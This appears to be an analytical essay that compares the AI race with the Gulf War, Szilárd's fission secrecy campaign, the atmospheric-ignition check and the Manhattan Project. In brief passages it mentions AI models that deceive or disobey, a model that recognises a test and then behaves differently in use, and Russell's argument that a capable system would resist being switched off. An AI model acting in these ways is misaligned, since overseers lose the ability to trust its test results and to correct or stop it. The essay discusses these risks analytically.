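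Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights were enough to win this decisively, though they were in no way what he calls "godlike".

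He then argues that superintelligence could produce a similar gap much faster. Billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories would turn their inventions into huge numbers of drones and missile interceptors. A country with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might have as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He even expects such a lead to overcome an enemy's nuclear weapons, which usually limit what an army can achieve with better tanks and aircraft.

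If AI makes military research *k* times faster, a lead of *L* years is worth *k* × *L* years at the old pace. A century of progress in a decade means *k* is 10, so a lead of two to three years would match the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would match it only if research ran at least 20 times faster. With a speed-up of three, which would still be extraordinary, a three-year lead would be worth only nine years. The war is some evidence of what a 30-year gap can do, but only evidence about AI can support the speed-up that is supposed to create the gap.

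Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, argued that Aschenbrenner's claim that human-level AI could arrive by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's technical judgement has held up well in the two years since. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where governments and companies have often not acted as he predicted. Export controls have loosened, for example, which he did not expect from a country protecting a decisive lead. These failures matter to the military argument because keeping a lead depends on politics as well as engineering.

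### What the Iraqis got wrong

Stephen Biddle, an American military analyst, thinks most people misread the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he set out to explain why the coalition lost so few troops. By his count, it lost 240 of 795,000, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, a famously one-sided victory. The best published forecast of coalition casualties in the Gulf was too high by a factor of three, and most were off by a factor of more than ten.

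Biddle argued that technology alone was not responsible. If it had been, bombing should have left few Iraqis able and willing to fight. But about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944, belonged to divisions that fought back. Coalition units with older equipment should also have suffered more than those with the newest. But US Marines in tanks from the 1960s, without the modern armour or heat-detecting sights of the Army's tanks, lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

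The best-documented battle took place in a sandstorm on 26 February, near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops, units of around 20 armoured vehicles each, came upon dug-in Iraqi Republican Guards, who fired back and later counterattacked. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire, with one soldier killed. Researchers later reconstructed the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation, and Biddle reran it under different conditions. When he gave the Americans older weapons, their losses rose about tenfold. He also corrected the Iraqis' mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and the failure to warn their troops that an attack was coming. He concluded that without such mistakes, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the pre-war forecasts, despite the new technology.

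On this account, skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Errors that earlier armies had often survived were deadlier against the new weapons, and those errors let the weapons perform as well as they had on the test range. China's military seems to have underrated the role of skill. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) criticises Chinese military documents for mentioning the quality of personnel but drawing their main lesson from the American idea that technology had revolutionised war.

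The political scientist Daryl Press disagreed with Biddle, arguing that the coalition had so many advantages that either its skill or its technology would have been enough. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered with details of the battle at Wadi al-Batin, which Press had used to argue that American tanks were almost invulnerable. At least 76 Iraqi tanks fought there at point-blank range and scored only four to eleven hits, but they destroyed four American tanks, and better gunners would presumably have destroyed more.

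Biddle also objected that Press had changed the question. Before the war, few people doubted that the coalition would win, and the surprise was how few soldiers it lost. But Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about who would win, so Press's question is more relevant to it. Even if Biddle is right about everything, a competent Iraqi army might only have increased the coalition's losses without preventing its victory. Higher losses would still matter, because a government that expects to lose tens of thousands of soldiers is less likely to start a war than one that expects to lose 240. Biddle's evidence therefore weakens the idea of an effortless conquest more than the idea that a large lead decides wars.

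It is also unclear how the division between skill and technology would apply to AI. In 1991 the coalition could buy better tanks, but it had to train the crews. A sufficiently capable AI system could plan operations, maintain vehicles and aim guns, in which case the side with the better system would gain an advantage in both skill and technology. A weaker side with an older system would gain some skill too, and might stop making the mistakes that made the Iraqis vulnerable. We can't determine from Biddle's findings which effect would be larger.

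### Armies change slowly, criminals don't

Armed forces can take a long time to adopt a weapon after it is invented. Ding and Dafoe studied how electricity, a general-purpose technology like AI, changed armed forces between the 1870s and the Second World War. It gave them searchlights, telephones, radio and guns fired from a central control station, along with factories that could turn out thousands of aircraft, but not the death rays that people at the time expected. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but only about half its battle fleet had centrally directed guns by 1914. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains disliked receiving orders at sea.

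Even when a technology spread slowly, some countries failed to catch up. Russia's army worked hard to electrify but had little electrical industry behind it. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans read its unencrypted radio messages and captured about 100,000 men. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. The same distinction helps explain Ethiopia's defeat in 1936. Menelik had bought rifles, which soldiers could learn to use quickly, but by 1936 war also depended on a whole industrial economy.

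If AI follows the timetable of electricity, counting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe suggest this as a possibility, but note that adoption may be speeding up in general. Aschenbrenner's scenario does not allow for such a delay. He could reply that AI, unlike electricity, might do much of the work of adapting organizations to it, such as redesigning factories and retraining navies. This seems right for software but much less certain for shipyards, procurement rules and captains' reluctance to take orders.

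The delay in armies' adoption of AI protects people from armies more than from everyone else. A fraudster has no organisation to rebuild and can use a new model on the day it comes out, and someone who uses AI to break into computers needs no factory. The delay is therefore a reason to worry about crime and sabotage before automated conquest, at least while the electricity comparison holds.

### Who decides what misuse is?

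Few people would call the coalition's use of guided bombs a misuse of technology, since Iraq had invaded Kuwait and the UN Security Council had authorised force. If Iraq had used the same bombs to take Kuwait, most people would call that misuse. Soldiers harm others deliberately in any war, so if misuse means deliberate harm, any use of an effective weapon in war counts. People usually call something misuse when they think the user had no right to do it, but they disagree about who may judge. In 1915, for example, German officials decided for themselves that releasing poison gas from cylinders was lawful.

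Anthropic and the US government have been fighting over this question in court. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

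Each side can point to a danger in the other's position. A private company that decides what an elected government may do with a weapon has a good deal of power without answering to voters. A government that accepts no limits except its own reading of the law is in Germany's position at Ypres. The disputed uses, surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets, don't require superintelligence, so people who want to prevent misuse have to deal with them now, whatever they expect from AI in the 2030s.

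The machine guns and the gas are also precedents mainly for present misuse. Governments could already buy or make these weapons, and they could adopt remedies such as export controls and treaties today. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War analogy is about future capability. He warns that an authoritarian government could gain a decisive lead and use it for conquest, which would be misuse by the owners of a more powerful system.

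None of this is evidence about loss of control, although new weapons did go wrong. At Loos, the wind blew some of the British gas back over British troops. In February 1991, a timing error in the software of an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia left it unable to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. But neither weapon had goals of its own or could resist correction, and engineers fixed the Patriot's software once they understood the error.

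Aschenbrenner does worry separately about keeping AI under control. He wants the United States to have a lead of two years instead of two months partly so that it has time to stop and make its systems safe. But his Gulf War comparison takes the success of that safety work for granted, because the coalition's crews controlled their tanks. Dubach makes the related point that Aschenbrenner's proposal for the US government to take over the leading AI laboratories also depends on AI remaining controllable. The Gulf War comparison could give a government a reason to build superintelligence before its rivals, but it provides no evidence about whether the system would follow orders.

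## Does the atomic bomb show that scientists can prepare for a danger before it exists?

People began arguing about how to control guns, gas and guided bombs only after those weapons existed. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, however, started worrying about atomic bombs in 1933, nearly twelve years before the first one exploded and five years before the discovery of nuclear fission, which powered it. People who want to prepare now for more capable AI often treat him as a forerunner.

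In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in England that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilárd, who had recently fled from Nazi Germany to London, read a newspaper report of the speech, which irritated him. He later said that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, every reaction could trigger two more, and a large enough lump of the element could run a power station or explode. He soon thought of bombs, partly because he had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined an atomic war.

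The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the story to answer colleagues who think dangerous AI is centuries away. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, pointed out that an authority may declare something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible. He added that this proved nothing about AI, and that a convincing argument for a small but real chance of disaster was enough. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, similarly concludes that prominent scientists have ridiculed so many ideas shortly before they came true that a strong dismissal is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

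### What an expert's dismissal is worth

British physicists had good reasons to doubt Szilárd. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on carbon and beryllium exchanging clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and the device it described would not have worked as a reactor, let alone a bomb. Weart agrees in *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the episode, that the mechanisms Szilárd was then considering were unworkable. The physicists' only mistake was to assume that no other mechanism existed. Similarly, refuting one story about how AI might become dangerous doesn't show that AI is safe.

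The story also reflects selection bias, because people remember Rutherford's remark for being wrong and forget the experts who correctly dismissed perpetual motion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that enthusiasts predict 100 radical technologies and 10 eventually arrive. Leading experts dismiss 6 of those 10 and 81 of the 90 that never arrive. Since 6 of the 87 dismissed technologies arrive, the experts' dismissal lowers a technology's chance only from 10% to about 7%. That makes it weak evidence, as Russell and Ord claim, but the technology was unlikely to begin with and still is. Sceptics can't settle the matter by citing experts, as Rutherford's mistake shows, but his mistake gives no reason to expect powerful AI.

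Rutherford may not have believed his own public statements. Ord mentions evidence that Rutherford privately told a War Office minister that nuclear energy might one day decide a war, and he may have wanted to discourage people from trying to release it. If so, his public statements were an even worse guide than an honest mistake would have been.

The argument is less needed now than it was in 2014. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies have since signed warnings about extinction, so sceptics can no longer claim that experts as a group dismiss the danger.

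### When should preparation begin?

People who accept that a danger is possible may still think it too distant to work on. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, asks them to imagine an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because the work could take an unknown amount of time. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. More recently, he told Noema, for *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, that most people he talks to think loss of control will now come before anyone can solve the problem of controlling AI.

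But starting early helps only if there is something useful to do, and Szilárd's first five years are discouraging. He searched for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, but had not yet tried uranium when others split it. He offered his patent to the War Office, which turned it down, and then to the Admiralty, which agreed in 1936 to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that people would think action "premature" until it was too late, and his colleagues ignored him.

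In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the missing reaction, fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Within about a week of hearing the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each realised that a chain reaction might be possible. So Szilárd's five-year start gave him very little advantage as a physicist, but it had given him time to think about secrecy, and he began campaigning for it almost immediately.

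AI developers have more evidence to work with than Szilárd had in 1934. They can experiment on models that already disobey instructions or deceive people, which is a little like having a small sample of the chain reaction to study. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) considered Szilárd's patent a reasonably good match for the AI safety efforts of the time, because both addressed a new kind of danger that few leading scientists took seriously and both offered little chance to learn from feedback. But it also looked for cases in which people acted at least fifteen years ahead. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2027 or even 2035 has less time than that, and would learn more from what the physicists did in 1939.

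### The attempt to keep fission secret

By then Szilárd was in New York, and so was Fermi, who had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. When Szilárd suggested keeping the new work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physicist Isidor Rabi then asked Fermi to explain, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

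Szilárd later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilárd it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord found the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers thought the conservative assumption was slow progress and safety researchers thought it was fast progress.

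In March 1939 teams in New York and Paris both found that fission releases neutrons. Szilárd and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the New York results. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision, and leading physicists in Britain promised to cooperate. The Paris team, under Joliot-Curie, refused. Weart gives several reasons. The French believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University had proposed. They needed the credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they expected the Germans to find out anyway. An American press release had also mistakenly credited a Washington team with the French discovery.

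On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

In April 1940, after the war had started, Szilárd tried again, asking for help from the government's uranium committee, which he had helped create. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. They did, and the results varied widely.

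| Finding | What the scientists did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutrons released per fission, April 1939** | The French published | Britain and Germany began official research |
| **Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, spring 1940** | Fermi reluctantly withheld it | German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied on scarce heavy water |
| **A reactor could make a new bomb fuel, later named plutonium, May 1940** | Louis Turner withheld it at Szilárd's request | German scientists had the same idea in July |
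| **Neptunium, a step towards plutonium, June 1940** | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published | Other physicists protested, and US censorship became almost complete |

Fermi's carbon measurement is the secret most likely to have mattered. German physicists needed a material to slow neutrons in a reactor, and their mistake about carbon left them dependent on a heavy water plant in Norway that the Allies could sabotage. But Soviet scientists published a correct measurement in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans apparently didn't notice it, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

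After the protests over neptunium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee, made up entirely of physicists, soon controlled what Americans could publish on the subject, more than a year before the United States entered the war. According to Bernstein, in *Secrets*, when Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, the details stayed out of print until after the war. But Soviet physicists noticed that prominent names had vanished from the American journals and guessed why.

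### Two studies of what the physicists achieved

Katja Grace's 72-page report, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), examines whether Szilárd deserves his reputation for foreseeing a disaster and reducing the risk. His predictions were impressive. He foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and its possible importance in a war with Germany. His actions achieved much less. It isn't clear whether he patented the idea to hide it or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. According to Hatz, Grace concluded that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best.

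The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on AI risk and had good reason to hope for a more inspiring result, which makes this one easier to trust. The result suggests that foreseeing a technology is easier than changing what people do with it. It doesn't show that early work is useless, because Szilárd was one man with little money and no official position.

Ord's study covers the whole bomb programme and gives a different reason for starting early. Some people have proposed building more powerful AI first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence, which would require a lead over rivals long enough to do the work. Ord doubts that developers would have one, because the Soviet Union stole so much from the American and British programmes. A British civil servant passed it a summary of his country's main report on the bomb in September 1941, at about the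 time American scientists first saw the report. Soviet spies eventually delivered 10,000 pages, by one Soviet estimate. Ord calculates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI companies protected their secrets no better, their rivals would be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside AI development.

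He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully. It had recruits in British universities who believed in communism, and it was a wartime ally, so helping it didn't feel like helping an enemy. A second difficulty is that using a stolen idea also takes materials. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* counts bomb designs among the most important things the spies passed on, since making a usable weapon takes more than bringing enough uranium or plutonium together. But the Soviet Union had a detailed design by October 1945 and still took until 1949 to test a bomb, partly because it was short of uranium. Similarly, a company that lost an idea to spies might keep much of its lead if its rivals lacked the chips to use it.

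Stolen model weights would be worse than a stolen design, however, because a thief with enough chips could run the system the same day. Ord's conclusion also doesn't depend entirely on spying, since independent discovery would shorten a lead too. By late 2026, several companies were releasing models of similar ability within weeks of one another.

### Eighty doublings

Szilárd was able to win over other physicists because they could measure the thing he was afraid of. What mattered was the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, called *k*. It is lower than the number of neutrons released, because some neutrons escape or hit nuclei that don't split. If a single fission starts the process, the total after *n* further generations is:

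1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ = (*k*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (*k* − 1)

A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in bombs, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If each fission causes two more, one fission leads to a total of 2⁸¹ − 1 after 80 doublings. That is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ atoms split, nearly the whole kilogram. Each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second.

| Further fissions per fission (*k*) | What happens |
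|---|---|
| 0.9 | The reaction dies out after about 10 fissions |
| 1.1 | About 565 generations split a kilogram, in around 6 millionths of a second |
| 2 | About 80 generations split a kilogram, in under a millionth of a second |

These figures do not account for hot uranium flying apart, which stops the reaction. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, and probably less than one kilogram of it split. But the simple model helps explain why the physicists' argument was productive. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and when it is comfortably above 1, there can be an explosion. Fermi and Szilárd disagreed about the odds, but they agreed on what to measure, and by mid-March 1939 each had done an experiment at Columbia to find out.

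The physicists could calculate less than people sometimes claim. In 1939 Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium. The following February Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated that "a pound or two" of almost pure uranium-235 would be enough. The official British report of 1941 predicted the size of the explosion to within a factor of about four but underestimated the cost of the factories by a factor of more than 40. Physicists could not have made these estimates before 1938, because nobody knew of a reaction that would work.

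### Does AI have a number like this?

The closest equivalent to the neutron count is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability *p* to each successive fragment of the text, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of one half. For years developers relied on *scaling laws*, smooth curves that show the loss falling as they add computing power and data, with each improvement requiring larger additions than the last.

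In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

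These measurements are better evidence of rapid progress than any story about Rutherford. But no known value of the loss marks a threshold the way *k* = 1 does for a chain reaction. Developers can't tell from the loss whether a model has become able to design a pathogen or escape their control, so they have to test it. They also can't tell from the loss what a model will try to do. And the trend in the loss changed within months, unlike the number of neutrons per fission, which was the same in every laboratory and every year.

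A closer equivalent of *k* would be the amount of further progress each advance in AI sets off, now that AI systems do some of the research. If each advance led to more than one other of the same size, progress would accelerate on its own. A sevenfold acceleration might be the start of such a process, but a surge in spending or one good idea about training could produce the same curve. The loss record doesn't show which of these is the cause, so it is a reason to watch closely and prepare, but not a calculation of the danger. Without a known threshold, developers also can't tell how far below it they are.

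### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. It might make the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea undergo nuclear fusion, and the reaction might spread around the world. The American physicists couldn't safely test this by experiment. Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running such a risk. After further calculations, the group concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. The assumptions in Teller's first estimate had been far too pessimistic.

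Hans Bethe, one of the physicists involved, later told the journalist John Horgan that by the time of the first test he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that he didn't think about the possibility while watching. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, which quotes the interview, defends the scientists for doing the calculations and reviewing them together. Ord also gives them credit for checking but thinks they did it badly, because secrecy prevented any outside review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work.

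He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got one three times as large. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion, but it added more than the form they were relying on. A defender of the 1942 check could answer that misjudging the size of an explosion is different from misjudging whether the air will burn. But the mistake in 1954 was to leave out an entire reaction, and a margin of safety is less reassuring when the calculation behind it may be incomplete.

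The general point can be written as a formula:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

A proof that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere rules out the danger only if the proof is correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the calculations and a 1% chance that the air would ignite if there was one. The overall risk would be one in 10,000. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths would be 230,000.

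Ord would have set up one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. Neither team requires a formula for the danger, so both would work for AI. AI companies could also set them up more easily than a secret wartime project could.

### A danger with no aims of its own

Apart from the risk of igniting the atmosphere, the physicists worried about what other people, especially Hitler, would do with a bomb, so most of their story is a precedent for future misuse. Ignition is closer to loss of control, because nobody would have wanted it and nobody could have stopped it once it began. But a correct calculation about nitrogen holds everywhere, whereas an AI model may try to get around precautions, or may recognise a test, pass it and then act differently in use.

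Russell, like Yampolskiy, thinks a machine could be dangerous without hostile desires. He argues that a sufficiently capable system with almost any objective will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. He compares giving AI the right goals to containment in fusion research, which physicists treat as a necessary part of their work. But nothing that happened between 1933 and 1945 supports or refutes his argument about objectives.

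### Warnings that helped to start the project

The physicists' warnings helped lead to the weapon they feared. In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs, and suggested that the United States work on them too. Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to begin production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack anyone. Germany gave up on a large bomb programme in 1942. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

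Grace's study suggests that the letter deserves less blame. Roosevelt set up a committee in response, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. According to Ord, the Americans sped up their work in 1941 because of the British report and a visit from Mark Oliphant, one of Britain's scientists. But the British work had also begun with a warning, so this evidence in Einstein and Szilárd's favor does not show that warning governments is safe.

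One reply is that somebody would have built the bomb anyway. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, the bomb would have arrived several years later and probably in several countries at once, though nobody can check this. Ord makes the more modest argument that, given what the physicists knew, a German monopoly was a serious danger, and trying to prevent it was reasonable despite the foreseeable harms.

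For AI, the lesson is that different kinds of preparation can have opposite effects. People who hear that a technology could destroy the world also learn that it is extremely powerful, and some of them will want it. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped found OpenAI. Research on how to control AI systems carries less of this risk than telling governments that a rival may build them first, though such research can still make the systems more useful and so speed up their development.

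### Secrecy again in 2026

Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to be far more secretive. *lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, quotes an account of the evening in 1939 when Teller and others tried to persuade Niels Bohr that fission results should stay secret. Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies are now practically handing their most important secrets to China. But the physicists' agreement only stopped colleagues from publishing and did not protect against spies, who are his main concern. Secrecy can also make safety worse. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe argue it can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. The ignition check is an example, because no outsider could review it.

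In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

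Nobody seems to have compared the request with the events of 1940 yet. In both cases, a few laboratories held results that could help an enemy, and secrecy depended on their cooperation. But in 1940 the scientists pressed for secrecy and the government left it to them, whereas in 2026 the government asked for more than the companies announced.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing the same month, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The French made much the same objection in 1939, and in January of that year it had taken about a week for someone else to make the same discovery about fission. The objection is stronger for cryptography, because few people outside the weapons and reactor projects needed Fermi's measurement of carbon, while banks, hospitals and governments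 worldwide need to know when to replace their encryption. If they hear too late, they will still be using it when someone else finds the same weakness.

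## Is the competition to build AI like the Manhattan Project and the nuclear arms race?

Politicians now offer the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. In February 2025, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the competition over AI "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both in arguing that the nuclear comparison has won out over some fifty others.

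In November 2025, President Donald Trump set up the Genesis Mission by executive order. According to the text on the blog Moon of Alabama (2025), he described a "race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The commission wanted the United States to acquire a powerful general technology before China does, and that plan needs the Manhattan Project as a template for winning a race. The president's Genesis Mission needs no such template. It is mainly a plan for the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with its supercomputers and data, which would be worth doing even if America had no rival.

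### What racing does to priorities

People who see AI as a race worry most about what a rival will be able to do in a few years, and they judge each precaution by how much time it takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing the race would cost a country $100 trillion and that each month of delay raises its chance of losing by one percentage point. A month's delay then has an expected cost of $1 trillion. Hardly any measure against biased hiring programs or underpaid data work could prevent that much harm, so anyone who accepts these figures will tolerate such harms to avoid delay.

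The managers of the Manhattan Project made choices of this kind. In 1943 the government moved about 1,500 people off their land around Hanford, in Washington state, to make room for plutonium reactors, and gave some of them only weeks to leave. From 1945 doctors working with the project injected plutonium into hospital patients without their informed consent, to find out how the body retains it and use that to estimate how much exposure workers could tolerate.

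The result depends heavily on *d*, which is close to zero if the rival is far behind or isn't racing. The calculation also leaves out the danger of rushing one's own work. A month of safety testing would justify the delay if it lowered the chance of an equally harmful loss of control by one percentage point. The existence of a rival is therefore not enough to justify hurrying, even for someone who cares only about future capability risk.

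### The rival that had given up

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $35 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942, and the first bomb was tested on 16 July 1945. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much. Its physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942 that a bomb would take years, and he lost interest. Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago that December, while the Germans still had no working reactor when they surrendered in May 1945.

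An opinion piece on Common Dreams uses this history to oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, pointing out that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the American project gathered momentum. But the Allies couldn't have known this in 1942, and starting the project was a reasonable precaution. In late 1944, an American intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Allies continued the work at full speed anyway, which is harder to defend.

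Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project from Liverpool, thought the only good reason to build a bomb was to stop Hitler from using one. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat heard late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. The authorities let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience before Hiroshima.

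American officials later underestimated the Soviet Union and then overestimated it. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the test had already taken place. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned against a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire. So the German case shows that fears of a rival can continue after the evidence stops supporting them, but not that such fears are usually exaggerated.

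China is a more visible rival than Germany was, because Chinese companies publish AI models that anyone can test. The US Military Academy's Modern War Institute attributes much recent progress, including that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to this kind of openness. Published models show a good deal about what a country can do, but much less about whether its government is trying to reach superintelligence first. The Allies' mistake was similarly about how hard Germany was trying to build a bomb, rather than whether it was able to.

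Philbrick (2026) reported in a Slate newsletter that Jacob Coxon left his job training new models at Anthropic in September 2026. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Unlike Rotblat, who left because the race was over, Coxon left because he thought his employers were racing. He could publish his reasons the day he left, but his departure, like Rotblat's, did not stop the work.

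### Why the physicists carried on

Rotblat later wrote that the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for other explanations, and most of those he found have counterparts in AI.

| Reason | In the case of the bomb | In the case of AI |
|---|---|---|
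| **Someone will do it anyway** | James Chadwick, later head of the British team on the project, decided in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, and took sleeping pills for at least 28 years | Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work |
| **The enemy will do it first** | Frisch and Peierls argued in 1940 that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one | Aschenbrenner wants America to stay ahead of China, and Anthropic has long argued that safety-minded companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless |
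| **It is a mark of national power** | Countries without the bomb resented those that had it and wanted their own | Trump's order speaks of global dominance, but developers seldom give this as their own reason |
| **It can't really happen** | Frederick Soddy said in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but thought this unlikely | Tallarita admits to feeling this way about superintelligence |

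Curiosity is another point of comparison. When asked about the dangers of his research, Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, but he had stopped giving that answer by 2023.

It is now awkward for the heads of the leading AI companies to justify their work by saying they doubt the danger, since several of them have signed a statement about the risk of extinction. They mainly argue that AI is inevitable and that an enemy would otherwise build it first. These reasons support each other, but fear of an enemy is a reason to continue only until the enemy stops, as Rotblat saw. The claim of inevitability has no such condition, which makes it convenient for anyone who wants to continue.

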